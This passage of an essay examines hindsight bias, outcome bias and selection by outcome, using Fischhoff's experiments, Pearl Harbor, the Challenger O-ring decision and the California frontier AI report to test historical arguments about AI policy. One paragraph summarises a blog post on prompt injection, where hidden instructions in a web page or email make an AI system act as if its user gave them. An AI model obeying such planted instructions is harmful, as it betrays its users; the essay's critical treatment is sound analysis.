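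Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.60 and 0.12, since the interval around Seda and colleagues' estimate reaches only to 0.37. The original experiment may explain part of it. In Fischhoff's second experiment the Gurkha passage, the most famous of his materials, had almost no effect. Students who heard of a British victory and tried to ignore it put its probability at 29.8%, against 29.4% for students who had not heard. The average rise over the passage's four endings was about one point, and nearly all of the experiment's 9.2-point average came from the riot and therapy cases. Fischhoff could explain this only as sampling error. A replication that relied heavily on the Gurkha passage could therefore fail without contradicting the 1975 results. The Brazilian participants may also have cared less about remote and emotionally neutral events, or understood the instructions differently.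 These are guesses, and testing them would require giving the same materials to people in several countries.

Other evidence suggests an effect between the two. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found an overall correlation of 0.17 (d of about 0.35), which it calls small. It also found that "almanac" questions, which ask for facts such as the distance between two cities, can produce unusually large effects, so results from quizzes may exaggerate the bias in judging history. More recently, 90 students at Heidelberg University showed a gap of nine points (d = 0.36). If answers are about as spread out elsewhere as they were in Heidelberg, the success in 2021 corresponds to roughly 15 points and the failure in Brazil to 3. Someone reading about an unfamiliar event can reasonably be expected to shift by nine or ten points, but any one reader's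 shift may be much smaller or larger.

In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that other researchers have found the bias in many laboratory and real settings, including medical diagnosis, patent evaluation and safety engineering. He discusses studies he especially likes, so they are not a neutral sample of the research. He also warns that people trying to learn from history will underestimate how many surprises the future holds if the past seems to hold none.

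### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

Psychologists now divide hindsight bias into three parts, which Roese and Vohs (2012) describe in *Hindsight Bias*, a research review. Memory distortion means that people misremember what they predicted. Inevitability is the sense that nothing else could have happened, and foreseeability is people's belief that they themselves saw the outcome coming.

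Hindsight bias can distort memories, make an outcome seem inevitable and make it seem foreseeable, which affects arguments from history in different ways. Memory distortion affects witnesses. A manager interviewed ten years after a bankruptcy may sincerely remember doubts that he did not have, and a historian who relies on the interview will record a warning that nobody gave. An impression of inevitability makes readers too ready to accept that people could have foreseen the outcome. It also makes them too ready to accept a claim about its cause, because a reader who thinks that an outcome had to happen will not look hard for other causes. Readers who think they would have predicted the outcome also tend to think that other people would have. Fischhoff's students seem to have guessed what others thought by imagining what they would have thought themselves.

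The three parts of hindsight bias can move in opposite directions. Groß and Bayen (2021), in *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, played 16 short everyday stories to 91 German adults, first without an ending and then, 10 to 15 minutes later, with a good or a bad one. On a scale from 0 to 100, people's memory of what they had expected moved 7.2 points towards the ending they heard, as hindsight bias predicts. But they rated the endings 12.6 points less foreseeable than before, and 8.5 points less inevitable.

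Groß and Bayen think the stories gave people too little material to explain the endings, especially the bad ones. This fits a more general result in Roese and Vohs's review, that hindsight bias is stronger when a simple causal explanation is available, and that "the better the story, the greater the hindsight bias". A surprising outcome increases the bias only if people find an explanation that resolves the surprise. A bare list of failed companies would therefore probably make failure look less foreseeable than one well-told story about Kodak in which every detail points to the bankruptcy.

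People's own stake in an event also affects their judgment of whether it was foreseeable. Groß and Bayen cite a study of a factory layoff in which workers who lost their jobs showed less hindsight bias than workers who kept them or other people in the community. Those who suffer from a bad outcome, or who might be blamed for it, have a motive to say that nobody could have seen it coming. If outsiders say Kodak's decline was obvious and its former managers say it was not, a historian should expect some error on both sides and give more weight to documents from the time than to either account.

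### When a shift is reasonable

Fischhoff himself raised the main objection, that people who change their estimates after hearing an outcome may be learning from it. He gives the example of a judge who has seen the Gurkhas win two of four identical struggles. If they win the fifth struggle, the judge should raise the estimate of their chances from 50%, and a simple count gives three out of five, or 60%.

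A reader can learn from a single war in the same way. Suppose a student reads the passage and finds it equally plausible that the British had a 20% or a 50% chance of winning. The student's estimate is then 35%. A British victory is more likely if the chance was 50%, so on learning that the British won, the student should give that possibility a weight of 0.25/0.35, or 71%. The student is then right to raise the estimate to about 41%.

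More generally, if someone's first estimate is m, and the variance of their uncertainty about the true chance is v, their estimate should rise to m + v/m when the outcome happens. With four possible endings, the average first estimate is 25%. A perfect reasoner would show Fischhoff's average rise of 10.8 points if the standard deviation of that uncertainty were about 16 points, which seems modest for someone who has read 150 words about a war. The rise for a British victory would need a standard deviation of about 28 points, which is harder to defend but not impossible.

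The first experiment therefore cannot prove that anyone made a mistake. The second and third are better evidence, because participants had to say what someone would think without knowing the outcome, and the students who did not know it had already given the right answer. Roese and Vohs similarly say that hindsight is useful when people apply it to present and future decisions, but may mislead when they use it to judge what someone should have known in the past. Someone designing rules for AI today should use everything that came out of the Challenger inquiry, but not all of it can fairly be used to blame the managers of 1986.

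The second experiment also has a weakness, because its result may depend on how people understand the question. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, argue that when an experimenter displays an outcome and then asks people to ignore it, many conclude that it must be relevant. They tested this on the Heidelberg students with four stories about scientific research, each with two possible outcomes. Students who saw the true outcome and tried to ignore it gave it an average probability of 58.85%, compared with 49.83% among those who had not seen it. When the researchers showed the first group the same story again without the outcome and asked them not to use what they had learned, their average fell to 49.22%, almost the same as the other group's.

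Salmen and colleagues conclude that knowing an outcome does not prevent an unbiased judgement. If they are right, the bias comes partly from conversation and is easier to undo than Fischhoff thought. But with two possible outcomes, a person who has no idea would also answer 50%, so the students may have just chosen the middle rather than recovered their earlier view of the evidence. A better test would use a story for which readers who don't know the outcome give one of the outcomes a probability of 20% or 80%.

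The students also rated whether their answers were more typical of hindsight or of foresight, and their ratings did not match how they had answered. An author who sincerely claims to have ignored the outcome may therefore be mistaken.

There is more evidence that hindsight bias comes from learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* reports an experiment in which 300 people estimated the sugar content of foods, learned some of the true values, tried to recall their first estimates and then judged new foods. The bias was associated with better estimates for the new foods, as in an earlier study on the populations of countries. Memories may thus shift towards the truth as a side effect of learning well. The foresight premise still fails if it rests on such memories, because getting better at estimating sugar does not make people better at recalling their earlier estimates.

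### Hindsight in written accounts

People in these experiments mostly learned the outcome from a single sentence, while readers of historical cases usually learn it from a book, article or post whose author already knew it. Von der Beck's (2018) doctoral dissertation at the University of Tübingen, *I knew it all along*, studied how the bias passes from writers to readers, with Wikipedia as its main example.

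Von der Beck explains how hindsight bias can enter Wikipedia articles even though the site's rules require a neutral point of view and sources that others can check. Someone who knows how an event ended looks for facts that lead up to that ending and thinks them more important than the rest. Like the usual story of Kodak, the resulting article can make the event look predictable even if every sentence is true and its editors never intended that effect.

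Von der Beck describes earlier work that compared versions of the same Wikipedia articles from before and after an event. Most articles showed no hindsight bias, but later versions of those about disasters suggested that the disaster had been foreseeable and likely, while earlier versions did not. People have a strong desire to explain disasters, and disasters are also the events they most often use as warnings about AI. Accounts of disasters such as the Challenger launch or the Fukushima nuclear accident may therefore be both the most likely to carry hindsight bias and the ones that matter most in arguments about AI strategy.

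In von der Beck's studies, an article's bias depended directly on its author's bias, and reading a biased article could increase the reader's bias. In *What Determines Hindsight Bias in Written Work?*, Meuer, Nestler and Oeberst (2023) used one field study and three experiments to look for the conditions that produce biased articles. In *Debiasing media articles*, the same psychologists looked for ways to prevent them, starting from the premise that biased texts can increase their readers' bias. If so, a case could look a little more inevitable each time another writer retells it, even if nobody adds a false fact.

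Writing in a group may not reduce hindsight bias. Von der Beck cites studies that found as much of it in groups as in individuals, and one that found more. When people share a bias, their errors do not cancel out. Several books that blame the same failure on the same missed warning are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, particularly if their authors read one another's work.

Von der Beck found that a plausible guess about what had happened produced a bias about as large as a certain outcome did. Her example is Malaysia Airlines flight MH370, which disappeared in 2014, leaving the public with only guesses about its fate. Many historical events, such as the Spanish conquest of Mexico, have undisputed outcomes, but their causes remain conjecture. A reader who accepts one explanation too early may start to see signs of it everywhere in the record.

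Knowing the outcome also distorts what readers remember of a text. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which people read about a romantic encounter, but only some read that it ended in rape. A week later, those who had read this ending misremembered earlier details in ways that fitted it. A reader who retells the Kodak story from memory may therefore pass on a more damning version than the one they read.

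### Outcome bias

Hindsight bias distorts judgements of how likely an outcome was, while outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. In 1988, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated outcome bias by asking people to evaluate medical decisions and gambles. People rated the same decision as better when it was described with a good result than with a bad one.

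The two biases often occur together. Roese and Vohs imagine a manager who hires someone with solid credentials and good recommendations. The employee performs poorly and loses the job. Senior management then finds "warning signs" that the manager should have noticed, and the manager gets a bad annual evaluation. Finding the warning signs is hindsight bias. Outcome bias alone could also lead to the bad evaluation, if senior management agreed that the candidate had looked excellent but still blamed the manager for the result.

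Outcome bias can occur even when the odds are known exactly. If someone accepts a bet that pays $100 on any roll of a die except a six, and loses $10 on a six, the chance of losing is one in six. It would be a mistake to call the bet foolish just because the die landed on six. Similarly, someone could grant that the company in the invented example was right to keep its old business and still call its managers complacent because the new technology happened to succeed.

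The outcome of a decision is some evidence of its quality, especially when little else is available. Suppose careful decisions fail 30% of the time and careless ones 60%. An observer who sees a decision fail should then raise the probability that it was careless from, say, 50% to 67%. But this reasoning applies only if the observer does not know how the decision was made. If the minutes of the meeting survive, with the options and the forecasts, the observer can judge directly whether the managers were careful, and the outcome should add very little.

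Successes need the same treatment, though people are less likely to ask whether a winner deserved to win. If Restall is right that Cortés was a mediocre captain who was very lucky, anyone who copies his methods because he won makes the same mistake as a critic who despises Kodak because it lost. The law recognises this problem for failures. Roese and Vohs note that courts in many countries must judge defendants only by what they could reasonably have known when they acted, but that experiments show hindsight bias affects these judgements anyway.

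### What reduces the bias

Telling people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it. Fischhoff warned people about it in 1977 and the bias persisted, and his 2025 review concludes that warnings have "no discernible effect". The Heidelberg students read an explanation of the bias before they began and still showed a gap of nine points. Acknowledging the danger of hindsight at the start of a case study therefore does little to remove it.

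A more promising method is to look for reasons why things could have gone differently. Roese and Vohs conclude that encouraging people to consider other causal explanations can reduce the bias, and von der Beck cites several studies in which thinking about other outcomes did so. Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, review methods for correcting biased judgement in general. They suggest that considering the opposite makes people less certain and less reliant on how easily they can imagine an event. In hindsight, people tend to see one chain of causes leading to what happened. Listing other outcomes restores some of the uncertainty they had beforehand, when they readily accepted that many causes could lead to many outcomes.

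For Kodak, this would mean explaining how the company could have made the same decisions and prospered. Digital cameras might have stayed low-resolution and expensive for another twenty years, or Sterling's drugs might have brought in enough money to pay off the debt. The kind of alternative probably matters. "If Kodak had sold its digital camera in 1975, it would have survived" is also a counterfactual, but it attributes the bankruptcy to a single cause and so makes the usual story more convincing. Keeping the decisions fixed and changing the outcome should do more to restore the uncertainty the managers faced.

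The Heidelberg experiment measured the effect of a different remedy, asking the question again with the outcome hidden. This immediately removed the whole nine-point gap. Two weeks later, 64 of the 90 students answered again. Those who had last judged the story with the outcome hidden gave it 54.22%, so about half of the gap had returned. Those who had last judged it with the outcome in view gave it 63.16%. People seem to stick to their last answer, which is a reason for readers to make their final written estimate without the outcome in view. But the students may simply have fallen back on 50%, so the true benefit could be smaller than these figures imply.

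In his 2025 review, Fischhoff suggests only that helping people reconstruct past perspectives might work. This requires material that does not depend on memory, such as forecasts, letters and minutes written before the outcome, including those that turned out to be wrong.

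## What people could have known at the time

Hindsight makes the one memo that predicted an outcome stand out from forty others that predicted something else. To judge fairly whether people could have foreseen the outcome, a reader has to weigh all forty-one memos as someone at the time would have. Historians and sociologists have studied how people get this wrong, and much of their evidence comes from the attack on Pearl Harbor and the Challenger disaster.

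### Presentism and the historian's fallacy

Presentism is reading present knowledge, categories or options back into the past. In *Historians' Fallacies* (1970), the historian David Hackett Fischer illustrates it with 25 imaginary events spread over five periods. A presentist keeps only the 15 events that connect to the present. Another historian also keeps 15, but takes every event from the first, third and fifth periods, and so can see which things died out and where events were heading. One of Fischer's real examples is a book that described American politics before parties as close to chaos. Its author judged the older factions by the parties that replaced them, while Fischer argues that factions worked very well in their own setting.

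The historian's fallacy is the assumption that people in the past understood their experience as a historian understands it later. Fischer illustrates it with an imagined letter from France, dated 24 May 1337, announcing that the Hundred Years' War began that day. The usual story of Kodak commits this fallacy when it assumes that the managers who saw the 1975 digital camera prototype knew they were looking at the start of an industry. It also involves presentism, because it picks that prototype out of everything Kodak's laboratories made that year on the grounds that digital cameras later mattered.

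Fischer also warns against overcorrecting for hindsight bias. Douglas Southall Freeman's biography of the Confederate general Robert E. Lee told readers only what Lee knew at each moment. Fischer thinks this was a mistake, because every reader knows who won the American Civil War and because hindsight has advantages that a historian should not give up. Hiding the outcome, which removed the bias in the Heidelberg experiment, helps a reader judge Lee's choices but does not help explain why he lost.

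### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

Before Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages. The American ambassador in Tokyo had sent home accurate information months earlier, and that morning an army radar operator tracked the incoming planes. Many people have concluded from these facts that someone was negligent or that the government let the attack happen.

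In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter argued that the Americans failed to anticipate the attack because they had too much irrelevant material, not because they lacked relevant material. She distinguished signals, which are evidence pointing to a particular danger, from noise, which is competing evidence that is useless for predicting that danger or points elsewhere. The officer who took the radar report, for example, thought the planes were American bombers due from California that morning. Much of what was noise for predicting the attack on Hawaii was good evidence about other places. A warning to commanders on 27 November named the Philippines, Thailand and Borneo among the likely targets, and Japan attacked the Philippines and Thailand within hours of Pearl Harbor.

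Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst in November 1941 gave an attack on Hawaii a 2% chance. A report that was five times more likely if Hawaii was a target would raise this to about 9%, and another that was three times more likely if Hawaii was not a target would lower it to about 3%. A historian who quotes only the first report leaves out the evidence against an attack and makes the analyst look reckless.

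The distinction between signals and noise does not show that nobody could have done better at Pearl Harbor. There is always noise, so the distinction could excuse any failure. Thomas Schelling's foreword to Wohlstetter's book blames the failure on "a poverty of expectations", meaning that officials worried about a few familiar dangers and did not consider others. Analysts can correct that without knowing the future. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) reanalyses the attack with a formal model of warnings and argues that the Japanese fleet's radio silence was informative and that analysts misread it. But Blum and Paté-Cornell built the model already knowing that this silence mattered. The foresight premise is easier to defend when somebody made the right judgement before the event and wrote it down, as happened the night before Challenger's launch.

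### The Challenger launch decision

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber rings called O-rings sealed the joint, and cold made them too stiff to close the gap quickly. In the usual story, the engineers knew this would happen and their managers overruled them. Amy Shira Teitel, writing for History, says that the O-ring "could only work properly above 53 degrees" Fahrenheit (12°C).

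Before the Challenger launch, nobody had established a temperature below which the shuttle's O-rings were unsafe. The engineers chose 53°F as the limit because that was the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. O-rings had also let gas through on a flight at 75°F.

The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs the launch decision from documents and testimony. On the afternoon before the launch, Robert Ebeling, a manager at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned how cold the night would be and called a meeting of engineers. At 5:45 p.m. Thiokol phoned NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was in charge of the boosters, to raise its concerns about the cold. Judson Lovingood, a Marshall manager, thought Thiokol was recommending a delay, but his colleague Stanley Reinartz thought it was only raising questions.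 Thiokol faxed charts to Marshall and, in a second call at about 8:45 p.m., advised against launching below 53°F. Marshall's managers challenged the advice. Thiokol's staff left the call to confer, and its managers reversed the recommendation while its engineers continued to object.

Thiokol's own managers overruled its engineers, and the senior NASA officials who approved the launch did not know about it. Reinartz testified that he had decided not to take the matter to the next level. The Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that the senior officials would have launched if they had known everything. That is plausible, but the Commission made this judgement after the accident, when it already knew the outcome.

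The Commission's evidence also shows why documents matter more than memories. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, testified that he had told "everyone" about the O-ring problem and that the flight review records would show it. The Commission found no mention of it in the reviews for Challenger's flight.

#### The missing flights

The engineers' charts didn't make a strong case. They gave a history of O-ring damage on earlier flights, but the flights with damage had launched at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious pattern. In its final statement that night, Thiokol called the temperature data inconclusive.

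The Commission later printed two plots, one of the flights with damage and one of all the flights. NASA had recovered and inspected the boosters from 23 earlier flights. The table groups those flights by joint temperature at launch.

| Temperature (°F) | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage in these joints |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63 | 4 | 4 |
| 66–69 | 6 | 0 |
| 70–75 | 8 | 3 |
| 76–81 | 5 | 0 |

Of the seven flights with damage, four were below 65°F and three were above it, which is little evidence of a link between temperature and damage. Across all 23 flights, including the 16 without damage, damage occurred on all four flights below 65°F and on 3 of the 19 above it.

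Three statisticians worked out what this implied. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the chance of an event changes with some measurement. If t is the temperature and p is the chance of damage to any one of the six main O-rings in these joints, their fitted curve is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156t

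Dalal and colleagues estimated that each O-ring had about a 14% chance of damage at 60°F, so one damaged ring or none would be typical. At 31°F, the temperature they used for Challenger's launch, the chance was about 82%, or roughly five rings out of six. Damage did not always lead to disaster, because hot gas also had to get past a second O-ring. Allowing for that, they put the probability of a catastrophic joint failure at 13% or more at 31°F, and at about 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F.

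One weakness of these estimates is that 31°F is 22 degrees colder than any flight in the data, so the 13% is reliable only if the curve keeps its shape far below the observed temperatures. That uncertainty should not have reassured NASA, since an unknown risk is a reason to wait when waiting does little harm. Ebeling's engineers had made that argument when they said they were "way below our data base".

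The other weakness is hindsight, because the statisticians knew to look at temperature. Engineers in 1985 were paying more attention to other suspects, such as the putty in the joints and the pressure of the leak tests. When Thiokol briefed Marshall on its plans for the seals that September, temperature did not come up. Someone who tries enough measurements will eventually find one that matches the damage by chance. But if temperature had no effect, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones only about one time in 250, and someone who tried ten irrelevant measurements would have only about a 4% chance of finding a match that good. Thiokol's laboratory tests had also given a physical reason to suspect the cold. People could therefore have found the signal in the data with methods that were common in 1986.

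The engineers had a few hours on the night before the Challenger launch, and nobody asked for the data on the undamaged flights. It is fairer to blame NASA for not having analyzed those data in the preceding months than to blame the people on the telephone call. In 1988 a National Academies committee reviewing how NASA handled shuttle hazards used these O-rings as a worked example of trend analysis, so its lesson also concerned routine procedure.

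Dalal and colleagues' estimate also makes it possible to judge the decision separately from its result. If the risk was 13%, Challenger had about a seven in eight chance of coming back safely. If it had, the decision to launch would have been just as bad, but almost nobody would now tell the story.

#### Normalization of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that engineers and managers gradually redefined seal damage as acceptable, a process she calls the normalization of deviance. Each time they found unexpected damage, they analysed it, decided that the margin was still sufficient and flew again. A safe flight then became a reason to accept slightly more damage on the next one. Vaughan rejects the idea that managers knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule. On her account, people mostly followed the rules, and the danger developed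 through ordinary work.

Much of the Challenger commission's evidence shows engineers as well as managers accepting the risk of O-ring erosion. The engineers' model had predicted that erosion would not exceed 0.090 inches if the main O-ring sealed. In June 1985 they examined a nozzle joint from an April flight and found 0.171 inches of erosion, along with damage to the backup ring. They concluded that the main ring had never sealed because the leak test pressure had been too low, so they raised the pressure and flights continued. In August, Thiokol and Marshall told NASA headquarters that it was "safe to continue flying" under certain conditions. In December, Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, although the repair was far from finished.

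Other documents fit Vaughan's account less well. On 31 July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote to his vice president that the company had "mistakenly accepted" flying with the problem, and warned of "loss of human life". So at least one insider noticed the process while it was happening, though his memo asked for a team to fix the joint rather than an end to flights, and it did not predict that Challenger would fail in the cold. Also in July 1985, Mulloy put a formal constraint on launches because of the O-rings, then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's. NASA's procedures required Marshall to report such constraints to the next level up, but the Rogers Commission found that it had not. Vaughan's account explains why the damage looked acceptable better than it explains why senior officials never heard of the constraint.

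*The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a December 2025 blog post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, argues that companies are coming to trust language model output even though they know it is unreliable. His main concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email and an AI system follows them as if they came from its user. He says companies give these systems access to files and accounts, then mistake the absence of a successful attack for security.

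Part of the comparison holds up without hindsight, because AI companies know about prompt injection and warn customers about it, much as Thiokol and Marshall knew about the erosion. Rehberger is also right that a run of successes can mislead. A shuttle with a 3% chance of disaster on each flight would still complete 24 flights safely about half the time. AI systems run far more often than shuttles fly, so a million uneventful sessions do show that accidents are rare under the same conditions. They show much less about what happens when attackers try harder, just as 24 flights in mild weather showed little about a launch on a freezing morning.

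The comparison is weaker on deviance itself. In NASA's design, hot gas was not supposed to reach the O-rings, and engineers could measure how far they had moved from that standard. AI companies never had an agreed standard for how much an unreliable model should be allowed to do, so critics and companies can disagree about whether anyone has relaxed one. Vaughan also identified the pattern after a disaster. Organisations often loosen a rule because experience has shown that it was too strict, and from the inside this can look like the pattern she identified. Rehberger's argument would be easier to test if companies wrote down in advance what rate of successful attacks would make them withdraw a feature. Outsiders could then see whether a company kept to its limit or moved it.

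### The California report

The people who planned shuttle flights had months of data about one kind of joint. Legislators who look to history for guidance on AI usually ask what governments should have foreseen about a whole industry, which is a harder question. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most powerful models, and asked three leading academics to prepare guidance. Their working group published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025 and the final version that June.

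The working group's stated method suits the foresight premise. The group looked for moments when regulation could have changed the outcome, and it used newspapers, journal articles and government documents from those moments, supplemented by later scholarship. It concluded from its three main cases that early design choices last, that companies should disclose what they know about risks, and that outsiders should check what companies claim. The cases differ greatly in how well they meet the foresight test.

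Of these cases, tobacco depends least on hindsight. Studies linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in 1950, and the US Surgeon General confirmed the link in 1964. Cigarette companies had confirmed it in their own research while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only that packets say smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Legislators had stronger options, since a South Dakota bill had proposed a skull and crossbones. The working group can therefore criticise the weak label without relying on ideas that came later.

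Its energy case is right about what oil companies hid but overstates what they knew. In 1968 a study for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, linked carbon dioxide to warming and rising seas. In 1980 the Institute published a booklet playing down the danger, six months after a scientist had warned its own task force that warming could halt economic growth. But the working group calls the companies' internal evidence "conclusive". In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, still said that natural variability might explain much of the warming so far, and that unequivocal detection of human-caused warming was probably a decade or more away. The companies had good forecasts, which later proved right. Even without certainty, they owed the public an honest account, so the case for disclosure still holds.

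The working group balances these with three cases in which rules worked: pesticides, building codes and seat belts. California requires pesticides to pass toxicity reviews and still has a very large farm industry. Homes still get built under codes that specify stair height. The United States required seat belts in new cars from 1968, over the car industry's opposition, and federal officials credit belts with saving more than 8,900 lives a year. Regulators needed little foresight in these cases because they could see the injuries before they acted. The cases therefore offer little evidence about acting before any harm appears, which is the hard problem for advanced AI. The working group itself points out that a person can buckle a seat belt but cannot opt out of AI's effects on society.

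#### Was there a chance to secure the internet?

The internet case depends most on what people could have foreseen. The working group argues that the US Defense Department and its researchers designed the early internet for a small, trusted community and left security weaknesses that later became too costly to remove. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a self-copying program that compromised 5–10% of all computers on the internet within a day. According to the working group, researchers had identified these vulnerabilities "decades earlier", and policymakers missed an opportunity to fix them. It cites a 1976 article in the journal *ACM Computing Surveys*, which reported 339 computer-related crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000.

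Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at Georgia Tech, reviewed the draft for the Internet Governance Project and denied that any such opportunity had existed. He notes that 1975 was six years before engineers defined the internet protocol and fifteen before the network opened to the public. Two decades before the Morris worm was 1968, when there was no internet to be vulnerable. The 1976 article blamed "the complexity and disorganization of most existing operating systems", so its remedy would have meant regulating computer makers. Mueller calls the argument anachronistic because it assumes knowledge and powers that regulators in 1975 did not have. He thinks people can usefully anticipate a technology's problems at most three or four years ahead.

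Computer scientists' writing from those years partly supports each side. Theodore Linden's 1976 article is about operating systems and proposes dividing programs into small compartments so that a fault in one cannot spread. Mueller is right that it does not mention a missed chance to secure a global network, and that "decades" is wrong. The final version of the California report still contains the claim.

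But Mueller understates what people knew about computer security in the 1970s. In 1972 James Anderson described, in a study for the US Air Force, how a program that fails to check the addresses it writes to could let an intruder insert code and take over a machine. Morris's worm used this kind of attack in 1988. In December 1973 Bob Metcalfe, a co-inventor of Ethernet, warned users of the ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, that their sites were not secured against remote access and that people were choosing easily guessed passwords, which the worm also exploited. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published design principles that engineers still teach, including giving each program only the access it needs.

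The evidence therefore supports the modest claim that experts in the 1970s knew about these kinds of weakness and had some remedies for them. It does not support the claim that a regulator could have secured today's internet, because nobody then foresaw billions of users or most of the ways criminals would exploit them. Encryption might have been a better example than the worm. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, has said that he worked on a secure version with the National Security Agency in the mid-1970s but could not share the technology because it was classified. There was an opportunity to improve security, though encrypting traffic would not have stopped a worm that exploited faulty programs.

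There is also evidence about what regulators could have achieved. In 1983 the Defense Department published criteria for trusted computer systems and tried to steer the market towards them by buying certified products. Certification was slow, and commercial buyers mostly ignored it. This suggests that knowing about a weakness was not enough, and it counts against the working group's idea of an opportunity that nobody used. Mueller is very confident about what early controls would have led to. He writes that telephone companies would have used them to protect their revenue and that authoritarian governments would have used them to block information. He may be right, and the failure of OSI, a set of networking standards that governments backed, gives his view some support. But neither he nor the working group can observe what would have happened.

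The working group is also imprecise about what the missed chance costs. It puts the cost at "millions of dollars annually" and then cites cybercrime losses of 0.9–4.1% of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions. Both figures cover insecurity in general, not just the part that better early design would have prevented.

Mueller's objection weakens the working group's use of history more than its recommendations. If officials can foresee only three or four years ahead, they have more reason to want regular information about what is going wrong. The working group mainly recommends disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, none of which requires predicting the technology's course.

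#### What readers of the draft said, and what became law

More than 60 people and organisations commented on the draft, and the working group published a summary. Some objected that AI companies already publish safety reports and cooperate more than tobacco and oil companies did. Others said that the cases "generally describe policy successes, but not policy failures", and proposed different ones. Tobacco policy failed for decades, so these critics may have meant failures caused by regulation. Stronger rules would have helped in all three main cases, and rules did help in all three short ones. None of the six is about a rule that did more harm than good, and the next section explains why this matters.

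The working group says it still disagrees with many of these criticisms. In the final version, it added more on incentives and on how state and federal rules relate. The summary does not mention Mueller's objection to the internet history.

In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and protects employees who raise concerns. In the law's opening findings, legislators credit the working group with recommending sound principles and repeat several of them. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, added its main transparency duties in July, after the final report appeared. The report therefore shaped the law, but legislators did not follow its advice against basing thresholds on general features of a company. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above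 $500 million.

It is harder to show that the historical cases made a difference. Wiener's vetoed 2024 bill provided for published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection before the working group wrote about tobacco, oil or the Morris worm. The cases may have made these measures easier to defend, but legislators had thought of them without the cases.

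## Survivorship bias and choosing cases by their outcome

Readers who asked the California working group for cases of failed policy were in effect objecting to selection by outcome, which means choosing cases because of how they ended. The working group may have had other reasons for its choices, but all six of its cases favour regulation, so readers can't learn from them how often regulation does more harm than good.

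### What a set of successes cannot reveal

*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) uses research on economic growth to show how badly choosing cases by their outcome can mislead. Scholars who wanted to know why some poor countries had grown quickly usually studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had tightly controlled workers and unions while their economies grew fastest, and many of the scholars concluded that controlling labour helps an economy grow. But to learn whether control of labour made a difference, they also needed to know how common it was in countries that grew slowly.

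Geddes scored developing countries from 1, for free unions that strike fairly often, to 4, for banned or wholly controlled unions or severe violence against workers. She compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. Across the developing world, the scores accounted for only 7% of the variation in growth, and countries with tighter control grew slightly more slowly, if anything. Some of the theories were meant only for countries that had already industrialised to some degree, and among those the scores accounted for 1%. Geddes adds that her test can't disprove the theory, because other differences between countries could hide a real effect. Her scores are also rough. Still, the five successes were very weak evidence for the theory.

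When Geddes looked at East Asia alone, the link reappeared, and the scores accounted for 56% of the variation. East Asian economies grew by 5.2% a year on average, compared with 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa, so choosing countries from that region had much the same effect as choosing them for their growth, although a regional specialist would not have intended it. Choosing famous cases probably has a similar effect in arguments about AI. Companies and rocket launches often become famous because they fail, so people who cite Kodak or Challenger tend to select for failure, though few of them set out to do so.

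Selecting cases by outcome is sometimes the right method, as Geddes's own second example shows. The sociologist Theda Skocpol explained the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions partly by foreign military threats. Geddes looked at Latin American countries with the social structure that Skocpol's theory requires, and found eight defeats in war that involved invasion or lost territory. Only one of them, Bolivia's in 1935, was followed by a revolution within 20 years, so defeat seldom leads to revolution. But in the sentence Geddes quotes, Skocpol claims that threats contributed to virtually all revolutionary crises, and testing that claim requires looking at revolutions. The Mexican and Nicaraguan revolutions, which followed no such defeat, are better evidence against it, though Geddes grants that lesser threats may have preceded them.

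Someone who claims that every major industrial disaster followed an ignored warning should likewise study disasters. But testing the claim that ignoring warnings leads to disaster requires studying ignored warnings, most of which probably led to nothing. The two claims sound alike and are easy to confuse. *Insights and Pitfalls*, a later article on selection bias in case studies, also attributes some disputes about it to misunderstandings about what a researcher is trying to explain.

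### Firms that were right to say no

Suppose that 100 firms dismiss a new technology. Ninety are right, because the technology fails or never reaches their customers, and ten are wrong and go bankrupt. A book about firms that missed the future will include only those ten. Every firm in the book dismissed the technology and went bankrupt, so dismissal seems always to lead to bankruptcy, although 90% of the firms that dismissed the technology were right.

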